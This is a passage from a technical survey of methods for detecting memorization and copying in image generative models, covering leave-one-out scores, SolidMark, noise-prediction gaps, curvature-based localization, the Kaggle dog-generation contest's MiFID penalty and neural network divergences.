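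Even a random choice made before publication can fail as a test of whether a model was trained on a work, because publishing the work changes what others write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published name a far higher probability, because many Wikipedia pages mention it.

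Zhang and colleagues accept evidence based on randomness that the data's owner controls. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article, where readers wouldn't see it or quote it. If the newspaper makes an accusation only when the model assigns the true number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. Random watermarks in the text work similarly. As in the permutation test, someone makes a random choice before training and later checks whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

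They also accept verbatim extraction of a long passage, because a model would almost never reproduce one by chance. For images, the nearest equivalent is a sample that matches a detailed training photograph almost pixel for pixel. A plain grey image would not count, since a model could easily produce one without having been trained on it.

Majhi and Bagchi faced the same problem with Stable Diffusion, which has no random split. They used training images that the model had apparently not memorized as the held-out set, so the test was exact only if these matched the memorized images in every relevant way. To check, they generated images from ordinary captions, which should have been no closer to one group than to the other. The overlap statistic and the nearest-image share showed no difference, but Z_U did in every comparison, even with relabelling. The two groups of real images were evidently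 not interchangeable, and Majhi and Bagchi treat the agreement of the other statistics as a diagnostic, not as proof.

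## How can one tell whether a particular training example was memorized?

The methods described so far search the training set for the originals of a model's samples. A patient or a photographer cannot rely on them to find out whether the model memorized one particular picture, because a model can store a picture that never appears in a batch of samples. Other methods start from a training example, or from a prompt, and measure how strongly the model has stored it. Some need a hundred training runs, while others need only the first step of generating one image.

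### Training with and without the example

The most direct approach is to train a model with the example and again without it, then compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to it. Van den Burg and Williams adapted this idea from earlier work on classifiers. Their leave-one-out score for a training example x_i is

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \setminus \{x_i\})$$

where D is the training set and D∖{x_i} is the same set without the example. P is an average over many training runs, because each run depends on its random starting point. A score of 0 means that including the example makes no difference. A score of 10 means that including it makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely.

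Retraining for every example would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the score. They split the training set at random into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time. They did this for ten different splits, giving 100 models. Each example was in the training data of 90 models but not the other ten. Its estimated score is the logarithm of its average probability under the 90 models, minus the same quantity for the ten.

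For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. They are this large because each image has 3,072 pixel values. A score of 97 means that including the image in the training set raises the probability by an average of about 3% per value.

Some of the images with high scores look odd, but others look much like images with low scores. The trained model's probabilities do not identify the high-scoring images either. Among 162,770 celebrity photographs, the researchers called the 5% with the highest scores highly memorized, and more than half of these had log probabilities within the middle 90% of all the photographs. One handwritten digit was an extreme outlier under models that had not trained on it, with a log probability of −178. Under models that had, its log probability was −97, about average for that digit.

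The scores did not correlate strongly with a ratio of nearest-neighbour distances. For each celebrity photograph, the researchers divided the distance to the closest validation image by the distance to the closest generated one, so a ratio above 1 suggests copying. This ratio depends on which samples the model happened to produce and on how well pixel distance captures likeness. The score measures how much the model's probability for an image depends on whether it was trained on that image, and this probability can rise enormously while remaining too small for the image ever to appear in a batch of samples.

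Duplicates can cause the opposite disagreement. If an image occurs twice in the training set, removing one copy changes little, so the score can be low even if the model often reproduces the image. Van den Burg and Williams set duplicates aside to study memorization in sparse regions of the data. They also leave open what counts as a high score, since values from different datasets are not comparable. Because the score averages over many training runs, it describes a way of training a model rather than any single released model.

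### Searching a GAN for a given image

The leave-one-out score needs likelihoods, which GANs do not provide. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, search the GAN's possible outputs for the one closest to a given image. The search starts from a random input z and adjusts it step by step to make the squared pixel difference between the generator's output G(z) and the target image y as small as possible:

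$$\min_z \lVert G(z) - y \rVert^2$$

The difference that remains is the recovery error. A low error is not evidence of memorization in itself, because a good generator can come close to faces it never saw. The researchers therefore compared the errors for training images with those for validation images:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median error (validation)} - \text{median error (training)}}{\text{median error (validation)}}$$

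They also applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, and took a P-value below 1% as a sign of overfitting.

They tested several kinds of generator on photographs of faces. One, called GLO, has no discriminator. It assigns each training image a fixed random code and learns to produce the image from that code. Another combines a discriminator with an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images.

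| Model | 128 training images | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 18% | 4% |
| Autoencoder with discriminator | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| Three ordinary GANs | – | – | – | 1–2% |

The test detected overfitting in every model trained on 8,192 images or fewer and in none trained on 26,000. Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in ordinary GANs but detectable in models that also learn to reconstruct their training images. But the table does not separate the effect of model type from that of the amount of data, because they could not train ordinary GANs well on the small sets, and the test found no overfitting in the other models when they were trained on 26,000 images.

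The search can also fail. For one GAN, a single attempt found a plausible match for only 68% of training images, and ten attempts from different starting points raised this to 98%. For a GAN trained on bedrooms, the search could not find even images that the model had generated, so the researchers excluded models of this kind. Anyone using the method should first try it on the model's own output, since otherwise a large error may only mean that the search got stuck. A few memorized images also have little effect on the median. To judge a single image, one would have to compare its error with the lowest errors among validation images.

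### Random borders as keys

Diffusion models can fill in a missing part of an image, and they do it much better for images they have memorized. But a model can often extend a blue sky without having seen the photograph, so a good completion may come from inference. SolidMark, the method of Kriplani and colleagues, replaces the missing part with something that the model cannot infer:

1. Before training, choose a random shade of grey for each image and add a border in that shade. The shade is the image's key.
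2. Train the model on the images with their borders.
3. Give the model a training image without its border, along with its caption, and have it paint the border. This is called outpainting.
4. Average the brightness of the painted border and compare it with the key.

The picture and caption don't predict the border's shade, so a model that has not memorized which shade goes with the image can only guess. The random number hidden in a newspaper's articles works the same way. A border four pixels wide is enough, and users can crop it from the generated images.

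A guess can be right by chance. If the shades are spread evenly between 0 (black) and 1 (white), a guess falls within 0.1 of the correct shade about 20% of the time, within 0.05 about 10% and within 0.005 about 1%. For a single image, only a match within 0.005 is much evidence of memorization.

Kriplani and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 web images with borders and used it to re-test four methods meant to reduce copying by altering the prompt or its encoding. An earlier study had found that these methods lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity by 4% to 16%. In the re-test, the number of recalled keys barely changed, with results from a 7% fall to a 5% rise. Kriplani and colleagues suggest that altering a prompt removes the cue for reproducing objects, while the image itself still triggers the model's memory of its exact pixels.

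The evidence for this is weak, because the model recalled few keys to begin with. In a companion experiment on the same 5,000 images, it came within 0.1 of the key for 1,085 images, within 0.05 for 557 and within 0.005 for 68. If the team queried every image and the shades were evenly spread, guessing alone would give about 1,000, 500 and 50. The percentages reported for the four methods imply similar starting counts. In that case, even a method that erased all memory of the keys could have lowered the counts by only about a tenth.

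The results for duplicated images are more convincing. The team repeated some images in the training set and gave each copy its own border. The model recalled at least one of the keys to within 0.005 for 10% of the images with two copies and 36% of those with five. Guessing would give about 2% and 5%.

SolidMark cannot be used on a model trained on unmarked images, because the borders must be added before training. The team trained a model with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 design from scratch on 200,000 bordered images and released it for other researchers to study.

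### The gap between two noise predictions

Text-to-image diffusion models offer a signal of memorization that requires neither retraining nor marked data. At each step of generation, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and moves the image in the direction of the difference. A memorized prompt leads to the same picture from any starting noise, so this difference must be much larger than it is for an ordinary prompt.

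Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure this pull as the average size of the difference over T steps:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \epsilon(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) \rVert_2$$

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε is the predicted noise, e_p is the encoded prompt and e_∅ is the encoding of an empty prompt. A large d indicates memorization. The measurement adds almost no computation, because generation already computes the predictions for both prompts, and it does not need the training images.

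The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 prompts known to produce copies, taken from Ryan Webster's 2023 list, and 2,000 prompts they assumed to be ordinary. They set the threshold so that 1% of the ordinary prompts triggered a false alarm. After the first step of generating a single image, which took 0.2 seconds, the gap identified 76% of the memorized prompts, and after ten steps it identified 94%. For comparison, they adapted the test for near-identical outputs from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generating 16 images per prompt and comparing them with SSCD. That test identified 52% and took 40 seconds.

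Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most flags can be false when memorization is rare. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a copy, then among 100,000 prompts the ten-step version would correctly flag about 94 of the 100 memorized ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so more than nine flags in ten would be false. A company can tolerate this if it responds to a flag only by generating a different image, but a single flag is poor evidence in a dispute over copying.

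To find the words responsible for the copying, Wen and colleagues also calculated how strongly each word's encoding affects the gap. In their examples, changing the two most influential words stopped the copying, while extensive changes to the other words did not.

Later detectors have little room for improvement on this list of prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) adds the angle between the change the prompt makes to the model's prediction and the prediction without a prompt, measured at a low noise level. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the image changes by an unusual amount between steps. Both papers compare their detectors with the gap and with a 2025 detector by Jeon and colleagues that measures how sharply peaked the model's probability is. The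 table shows the share of memorized prompts each detector identified from one image per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Measured by Asthana and Belagiannis | Measured by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between noise predictions | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Detector by Jeon and colleagues | 90.8% | 84.8% |
| The study's own detector | 93.5% | 92.2% |

The two results for the detector by Jeon and colleagues differ by six points, which is more than either new detector improves on the gap. The setups differed slightly, for example in the number of steps. The more useful contributions from 2026 address which part of an image the model copied and whether it has stored images that it does not normally output, neither of which the gap measures.

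### Which part of the image is a copy?

Many copies are partial. For example, Stable Diffusion may reproduce the room in a training photograph exactly and vary only the pattern on the curtains. Because the room hardly changes between generated images, the model's probability distribution has high curvature in that area, meaning the probability falls steeply when a pixel there changes. For a pixel whose value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the curvature is 1/s².

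High curvature can also have an innocent cause. If a prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels can hardly vary in any image that follows it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, therefore subtract the curvature under a baseline that fits the training data less closely. The simplest baseline is the same model without the prompt:

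$$\Delta h = \mathrm{diag}(-H(x_t, c)) - \mathrm{diag}(-H(x_t))$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log probability, c is the prompt, and diag picks out one value for each position in the image. Kim and Lee compute this at the last step, when the image is nearly finished. By then, the model can predict the black background even without the prompt.

Suppose a background pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01 with or without the prompt. Its curvature is 10,000 in both cases, so the difference is zero. A pixel in a copied sofa might have a standard deviation of 0.01 with the prompt and 0.05 without it. The difference is then 10,000 − 400 = 9,600, which marks the sofa as copied.

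To test the method, Kim and Lee used masks that show which areas stay the same across near-duplicate training images. They scored each method by the overlap between the area it marked and the mask, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. For partial copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the curvature difference scored 0.90, an earlier method based on the network's attention to the prompt scored 0.75, and curvature without subtraction scored 0.59. Marking the whole image would have scored 0.56. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the curvature difference beat the attention method by only 0.01, and it fell behind when the test included ordinary images. Kim and Lee chose the best threshold for each method on the test images themselves, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

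Kim and Lee also explain why the gap between noise predictions works. They prove that, averaged over prompts, the squared gap at each position equals the curvature difference there. The size of the gap over the whole image therefore approximates the total curvature that remains after subtracting the part due to simple content. This subtraction is also essential for detecting memorized prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1% false alarms and four images per prompt, raw curvature identified 8% of memorized prompts, while the curvature difference identified 98%. The method applies only to areas that the model reproduces almost exactly. It does not detect an imitated style or a celebrity's likeness, which can vary across the whole image.

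### Images that the model stores but does not output

All these tests on Stable Diffusion used prompts already known to produce copies, so they do not cover images that a model has stored but rarely or never generates. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) measure how strongly a model retains a given image, whether or not it ever generates that image.

They fix the noise level σ and treat the image as if it contained that much noise. The model removes the supposed noise, and its output becomes the next input:

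$$x_{k+1} = D_\sigma(x_k)$$

D_σ is the model's estimate of the clean image at noise level σ, and x_0 is the image under test. Repeated denoising hardly changes the image when σ is very low, but makes any image drift towards a blurry average when σ is very high. The critical scale σ_c is the highest noise level at which the image stays within a set distance of x_0 for a set number of rounds.

For an idealised model, the researchers prove that σ_c grows with an image's distance from the rest of the data and with its number of copies. When the rest of the data is a single point at distance d, and the image makes up a small share θ of the training set, σ_c is roughly

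$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

Doubling the distance doubles σ_c, but adding a second copy of an image to a training set of 50,000 raises its σ_c by only about 3%. An isolated image can therefore have a high σ_c even if it occurs only once, although the model will seldom generate an image that makes up so little of the data.

The researchers first tested σ_c on duplicated images by training a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 images repeated between 2 and 800 times. The median σ_c was between 1.04 and 1.43 for images with at least eight copies, 0.142 for images that occurred once and 0.137 for images outside the training set. In a model trained without the duplicates, the same 64 images had values between 0.12 and 0.27, so the repetition caused the high values. Because 0.142 and 0.137 are so close, σ_c cannot be used to tell whether an ordinary image was in the training set, only whether the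 model has stored an image unusually strongly.

They then added unusual images, with 1 to 32 copies of each, to a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and drew 100,000 samples from each of two models. An added image appeared among the samples only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of it. The researchers flagged an image if its σ_c exceeded that of 95% of similar images they had not added, which allows 5% false alarms. Among the added images that never appeared in the samples, this test flagged 88% of coloured handwritten digits, 49% of photographed house numbers, 26% of extra CIFAR-10 images and 22% of objects from CIFAR-100, a related dataset. These shares are well above 5%, but they come from small models and at most 72 images of each kind.

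On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method was no better than the gap at separating memorized images from other training images. Its best version had an AUC of 0.997 for full copies and 0.993 for partial ones, against 0.999 for the gap on both. It was better at detecting whether the model had stored an image together with a particular caption. The researchers gave memorized images one another's captions and compared σ_c with and without the caption. This separated correct from swapped captions with an AUC of 0.908 for full copies, against 0.606 for the gap. The gap depends only on the prompt, and a swapped caption is still a memorized prompt. But the version of σ_c that was best at recognising swapped captions was much worse at basic detection, with an AUC of 0.857 for full copies, so the choice of version depends on the question.

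### What each method requires

The table also includes repeated generation, which checks whether many images from one prompt are nearly identical.

| Method | Starts from | Requires | Usable on an existing model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | A training example | Likelihoods and many retrained models | No, it describes the training method |
| Latent recovery | An image | The generator's weights and held-out images | Yes |
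| SolidMark | A training example | Marked training data and a model that can outpaint | Only if its training images had borders |
| Gap between noise predictions | A prompt | Both predictions, and ordinary prompts to set a threshold | Yes |
| Curvature difference | A prompt and the image it produces | The weights and a less closely fitted baseline | Yes |
| Critical scale | An image, with or without a caption | The model's noise predictions for that image, and comparable images to set a threshold | Yes |
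| Repeated generation | A prompt | Only samples | Yes |

A developer has access to everything in the table and can choose a method by the resources it needs. The gap suits a company that wants to check every prompt as users submit it, and SolidMark suits one that plans ahead and wants to compare training methods. A hospital that trains a diffusion model on scans without captions has no prompts to check, so it cannot use the gap. The critical scale works without prompts, but setting a threshold requires comparable scans that were not in the model's training data.

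A photographer who suspects a commercial image service of memorizing a picture is in the weakest position to check. The service usually returns only finished images, so the photographer has to rely on repeated generation, the slower and less accurate method in the comparison by Wen and colleagues. The photographer also has to find a prompt that triggers the copy, and someone else may have written the caption the model was trained on.

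## What happened when a public contest penalised copying?

In the summer of 2019 Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offered prizes for the best computer-generated pictures of dogs. The organisers expected some contestants to submit disguised training photographs, which would score well on FID, so they multiplied an entry's FID by a penalty if its images were too close to the training set. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest and its results. The penalty exposed much of the cheating, but the organisers had to read contestants' code to find the rest. They also concluded that legitimate models memorize more as their FID improves, but their evidence for this is weaker.

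### The rules

Contestants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs, covering 120 breeds. They submitted code that trained a model and generated 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, all within nine hours on one graphics processor. The code ran in a sealed environment without internet access, so it could not download more photographs or a pretrained model, or continue training from an earlier session. The time limit also kept contestants from winning simply by using more computing power.

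Bai and colleagues counted 11,192 submissions from 924 teams. The organisers' workshop abstract, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), reports over 37,000 submissions, probably using a broader count. Each team picked two final entries and was ranked by the better one. The top five teams won $2,000 each, and the top 100 received Kaggle medals.

Every entry had a public score, which contestants saw during the contest, and a private score, which decided the prizes. The organisers calculated the public score with Inception-V3 and the training photographs. *Generative Dog Images 2nd place solution (Japanese)* (yabea, 2019) notes that anyone could compute it at home. The private score used NASNet, another network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and a reference set that added dog photographs from private collections and the internet. Contestants knew neither the network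 nor the extra photographs, so they could not tune their models to them.

### The penalty formula

The score is called Memorization-Informed FID, or MiFID:

$$\mathrm{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \mathrm{FID}, \qquad m_\tau = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here m_τ is the penalty, s is the memorization distance, τ is a threshold, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To find s, the organisers took each generated image, found the training image with the most similar features, and averaged the distances between them:

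$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \left(1 - \frac{|g_i \cdot t_j|}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert t_j \rVert}\right)$$

Here g_i is the feature vector of the i-th of n generated images, and t_j is that of the j-th training image. The expression in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A low s means the samples lie close to training images.

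Suppose a model has an FID of 20 and a memorization distance of 0.05, which is below the threshold. Ignoring ε, the penalty is 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the MiFID is 20 × 20 = 400.

The threshold prevents the penalty from applying to models that don't copy. Without it, a model at a distance of 0.3 from the training set would have its FID multiplied by 3.3, while a model whose output barely resembled dogs would be farther away and get a smaller multiplier.

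### A jump and an average

The threshold and the averaging each create a problem. The table applies the formula to five invented models with the same FID. It uses a threshold of 0.1, the default for *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)* in the evaluation library TorchMetrics.

| Model | FID | Memorization distance | Penalty | MiFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most samples close to training images | 20 | 0.050 | 20 | 400 |
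| Just below the threshold | 20 | 0.099 | 10.1 | 202 |
| Just above the threshold | 20 | 0.101 | 1 | 20 |
| 5% exact copies, the rest at 0.3 | 20 | 0.285 | 1 | 20 |
| No copies, all samples at 0.3 | 20 | 0.300 | 1 | 20 |

The models in the second and third rows differ by only 0.002 in distance, yet one scores ten times worse. At the threshold, the penalty jumps from 1 to 1/τ, so a lower threshold makes the jump larger. A cheat whose entry falls slightly below the threshold can avoid the whole penalty by distorting the images a little. An honest contestant can also incur the full penalty because of an imperceptible difference.

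The model in the fourth row copied 500 of its 10,000 images exactly. Its distance is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.285, so its MiFID is the same as if it had copied nothing. With a threshold of 0.1, this model could copy almost two-thirds of its output before the penalty applied. A higher threshold would penalise it at a lower rate of copying, but would also penalise more models that don't copy. Scoring each image separately avoids the averaging, as in the index that Deo and colleagues designed for MRI scans.

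Multiplying FID by the penalty also leaves an exact copy of the training set with a perfect score, because zero times any finite penalty is zero. This could not happen in the contest, because a sample of 10,000 images cannot reproduce a training set of 20,579, and the private score used extra photographs. It could happen elsewhere if the sample is as large as the training set.

### How contestants cheated

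Bai and colleagues read the code behind the 1,000 top-ranked entries and labelled the ways it copied. The penalty generally caught the crudest programs, which cropped, blended, distorted or added noise to training photographs.

Other programs trained a network to produce a particular training photograph for each input. Each input was a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identified the photograph. Reviewers could recognise these networks easily because they did not have the structure of a GAN.

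Some contestants fed training photographs into autoencoders and submitted the reconstructions, which were slightly degraded and could therefore be far enough from the originals to avoid the penalty. A VAE can be used the same way. It is a legitimate generator when its codes are random, but it reproduces the training set when the codes come from encoded training photographs, so a reviewer has to check where the codes come from.

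The most elaborate method was the memorization GAN, which has the usual generator and discriminator but trains them differently:

1. Train the discriminator only on training photographs, never on generated images. It learns to recognise members of the training set.
2. Freeze the discriminator and train the generator to satisfy it.
3. Give the generator one-hot vectors as input, so that each one comes to produce one training photograph.

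Memorization GANs were among the best-scoring entries. After a long debate over whether to allow them, the organisers banned them.

Bai and colleagues base their later analysis on 500 legitimate entries. At one point they say these were all the legitimate entries, which would mean that about half of the top 1,000 had cheated.

### Setting the threshold and reviewing the code

The organisers chose the threshold after the contest closed, during a two-week review. They could then fit it to the entries they had received. They also selected the private network by how well it separated cheating from honest entries. They roughly labelled some of the submissions, using clues from the contest, and computed what they call the memorization margin of each candidate network M:

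$$d(M) = \min_\tau \sum_{e} \left(s_e - \tau\right)^2$$

The sum runs over entries, and s_e is the memorization distance of entry e. They chose NASNet because it had the largest margin, and they set the threshold to the τ that gives the minimum.

As printed, this rule is odd because its formula doesn't use the labels. The mean minimises a sum of squared differences, so the threshold is the average distance of the entries, and the network whose distances vary most has the largest margin. Doubling every distance would quadruple the margin without separating cheats from honest entries any better, and NASNet's distances did cover about twice the range of Inception's. The rule probably worked because cheating and honest entries formed two distinct groups under both networks, so the average fell between them.

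Honest and cheating entries overlapped a little, so the organisers added two procedures. Contestants who believed that the penalty was a mistake could submit a rebuttal, and the organisers reviewed code to catch cheats whose images differed enough from the training set to avoid the penalty. The review was slow because it required expert knowledge of generative models, so the organisers limited it to what the prizes required. To keep the top 100 teams free of deliberate copying, they set the threshold so that the penalty would deal with most cheats ranked below 100, and reviewed enough code by hand to clear the places above. They estimate that this made the review about five times faster.

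Failing to flag cheating entries was a bigger problem than penalising them too lightly. With Inception features, the organisers' histogram of memorization distances runs from about 0.10 to 0.24, so a flagged entry in that range has its FID multiplied by between 4 and 10. The runner-up's legitimate model reached an FID of about 15 on the contestant's own measurements. A cheating entry at a distance of 0.12 would need an FID below 1.8 to beat it. An entry just above the threshold would escape the penalty and need only an FID below 15, which a set of slightly degraded training photographs could easily achieve.

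The penalty also influenced honest contestants. The contestant yabea reports that two standard techniques, spectral normalization (which limits how sharply a network's output can change) and a particular choice of starting weights, helped make the model's images less similar to the training photographs. It is unclear whether such changes reduced copying or only moved the samples further from those photographs.

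### Do honest models copy more as they improve?

Among the 500 legitimate entries, FID and memorization distance had an almost perfect linear correlation, at 0.964 on one leaderboard and 0.955 on the other. Models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training set. Most entries were versions of well-known GANs, and none was designed to copy. Bai and colleagues conclude that unintentional memorization is a serious and common problem in popular generative models.

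They acknowledge that some correlation is expected, since a good model should produce images close to real ones. But they write that the correlation was still high among the top 100 entries, where people could barely see any difference in quality. They give no figure for this correlation. They reason that if quality was about equal, a fair quality score should not depend on the distance to the nearest training image.

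The paper's appendix gives reason to doubt that the top 100 entries were similar in quality. It shows random samples from the teams ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100, and according to the caption, quality visibly declines down the ranking. If the entries did differ in quality, that alone could explain the correlation.

A poor image of a dog, with distorted legs or a smeared face, has features unlike those of any real photograph, so it lies far from all of them. As a model improves, its samples move closer to real dog photographs, including the training ones. FID and the memorization distance use the same network's features, so both fall. Majhi and Bagchi's Gaussian example shows the same effect without any copying. The model with the correct spread has a lower Fréchet distance than the one that is too spread out, and its samples lie closer to the training points.

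A control with unseen images could show whether the correlation reflects realism or copying. If the correlation is equally strong when the memorization distance is measured to dogs that no model trained on, it reflects realism. Stein and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-10. The organisers had suitable photographs, because the private score included dogs from outside the training set, but they report neither this comparison nor a count of copied images among the legitimate entries.

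Other studies of GANs also suggest that realism is the main explanation for the contest's correlation. Webster and colleagues could not detect overfitting in ordinary GANs trained on 26,000 faces, a set only slightly larger than the contest's, and Xu and colleagues found it only with very small training sets. Both tests could miss a few copies. Van den Burg and Williams found copied cars in the published samples of diffusion models, so unintentional copying does happen, but the correlation does not show how often it happens in GANs.

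Copying can also improve FID directly when a model is large for its dataset. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* found that, as the training set grows, FID temporarily worsens around the size where copying stops. This happened for every model size on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of face photographs, and for the largest model on a set of clothing images. Around that size, models that still copied could have better FIDs than models trained on slightly more data that had just stopped copying. A correlation between FID and closeness to the training set would then partly reflect copying. Differences in the amount of data cannot explain the contest results, though, because all the entries trained on the same photographs.

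### The winners depended on the feature network

Bai and colleagues also compared the entries' FIDs on the two leaderboards. Across all 1,675 final entries, the rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.935. But those entries included very bad ones, which rank near the bottom on any score, and cheating ones, which did well with both networks. Among the 500 legitimate entries, an entry's rank differed between the leaderboards by an average of 94.7 places, or 18.9% of the field. The two top fives had only one entry in common.

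If the two rankings had been unrelated, the average difference would have been about 167 places, a third of the list. The actual average was more than half of that. Bai and colleagues note that papers often announce a new best model based on an FID improvement of less than 5%, and they advise taking such claims "with a grain of salt".

They attribute the change in rank to the feature network, but the private score also used different real photographs, so some of the change may come from the photographs. To separate the two effects, they would have had to score every entry with both networks against the same photographs. The later study by Stein and colleagues, which compared networks with human judgments, is stronger evidence that the choice of network matters.

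### What became of MiFID

Bai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few formal studies had benchmarked both quality and memorization, and that no comprehensive score covered both. They recommend MiFID as a quick way to profile contest entries, and say it is not a general replacement for FID. Other researchers have tried to build a general score, including FLD and neural network divergences. Neural network divergences rate a model by how well a newly trained network can tell its samples from real ones.

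MiFID spread beyond the contest. The 2021 survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* lists it among the new variants of FID. Anyone can compute it in a few lines of code with TorchMetrics, but that version lacks the steps that made it work in the contest. The organisers fitted their threshold to entries they knew to be honest or dishonest, which a researcher with a single new model doesn't have. The library's default threshold of 0.1 lies at the bottom edge of the contest's histogram for Inception features. That histogram includes cheating entries, so the default would have penalised few of them.

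The library's version also uses a single set of real images for both the FID and the penalty. A researcher who follows the usual advice and computes FID against held-out images would therefore be checking for copies of images the model never saw. To use held-out images for quality and training images for copying, the researcher has to calculate the two parts separately.

Kaggle still uses MiFID in a contest for beginners, who train models on 300 paintings and 7,038 photographs to turn photographs into paintings in the style of Claude Monet. Reinart (2025), in *Kaggle Getting Started Competition*, a notebook for a university course, sets a goal of 60 or less on the leaderboard. *From Photos to Monet*, on farzat.xyz, reports a score of 70.76 for a plain model and 59.90 for a version with extra training objectives for style and content.

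These figures do not show whether the penalty applied. A MiFID of 60 could be an FID of 60 without a penalty, or an FID of 3 penalised for a distance of 0.05. The first is far more likely for beginners' models, so the scores are probably unpenalised FIDs.

Some recent papers report quality and copying separately. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, from 2025, does so with FID and SSCD. Its researchers set the similarity cut-off for embryo images at 0.85, far above the usual 0.5, after examining their own data. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, from November 2026, reports FID alongside the share of samples that the ratio rule marks as copies. If a model in that study got a better FID by copying more, readers could see both changes. MiFID multiplies the two measures together when the memorization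 distance is below the threshold, and does not reflect copying at all when the distance is above it.

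## Can a single score be built that copying cannot win?

MiFID multiplies FID by a penalty when samples lie too close to the training set. Other researchers have tried to design scores on which copying does badly without a separate penalty. These scores can detect a model that outputs only its training set, but a model that copies some of the time, or copies with small changes, can still score well.

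### Why the score needs a large sample

The argument by Gulrajani and colleagues about replacing a model with a list of m² of its own outputs also gives a bound. A random batch of m items from the list has no repeats about 61% of the time, so the good model could have produced it. If m samples are always enough to estimate the score to within ε, the estimate for such a batch must be within ε of both true scores, which therefore differ by less than 2ε:

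$$|D(p, q_{\text{good}}) - D(p, q_{\text{bad}})| < 2\epsilon$$

Here D is the score, p is the true distribution, q_good is the good model and q_bad is the list.

Now let the good model be the true distribution itself and let the list be the training set. The training set's score must then be almost perfect, which leaves a model q almost no room to meet the researchers' minimum standard:

$$D(p, q) < D(p, \hat p_{\text{train}})$$

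where p̂_train is a model that replays the training set.

A large sample is necessary but not sufficient, since FID uses 50,000 images and still misses copying. A score also can't require too many samples to be practical. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of points has to move to become another, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With practical sample sizes, it tends to favour models that produce blurry images. There is some room between these extremes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a GAN can produce 50 million samples with a reasonable amount of compute.

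### A network trained to tell real images from generated ones

The remedy that Gulrajani and colleagues propose is a neural network divergence. A researcher trains a new network, called the critic, to distinguish a model's samples from held-out real images, and the score is how well the critic succeeds:

$$D_{\mathrm{NN}}(p,q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\big(f(x_p), f(x_q)\big)\right]$$

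Here x_p is a real image, x_q is a generated one, and f is a critic from a family 𝓕 of networks with the same design. Δ measures how well the critic's outputs separate the two images, and "sup" is the highest value any critic in the family can reach. A low value means even the best critic has trouble telling the two apart.

The CNN divergence, for example, uses a small image network with three convolutional layers as its critic. The critic trains for 100,000 steps on batches of 256, so it processes about 25 million generated images. If the model is replaying 50,000 training images, each one appears about 500 times, often enough for the critic to memorize it. If the model keeps producing new images, the critic can't do this. The method therefore detects copying through repetition in the model's output and doesn't need the training set. A larger critic can memorize more images, so the designer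 can adjust how many images a model would have to store for copying to give it an advantage.

The researchers compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a model that replays the training set. In the table, higher is better for the Inception Score, an older quality score, and lower is better for the others.

| Score | GAN | Replayed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
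| FID against held-out images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| CNN divergence against held-out images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Replay wins easily on the first three rows. It also wins the fourth, because the critic there compares the training set with itself. The GAN wins only in the last row.

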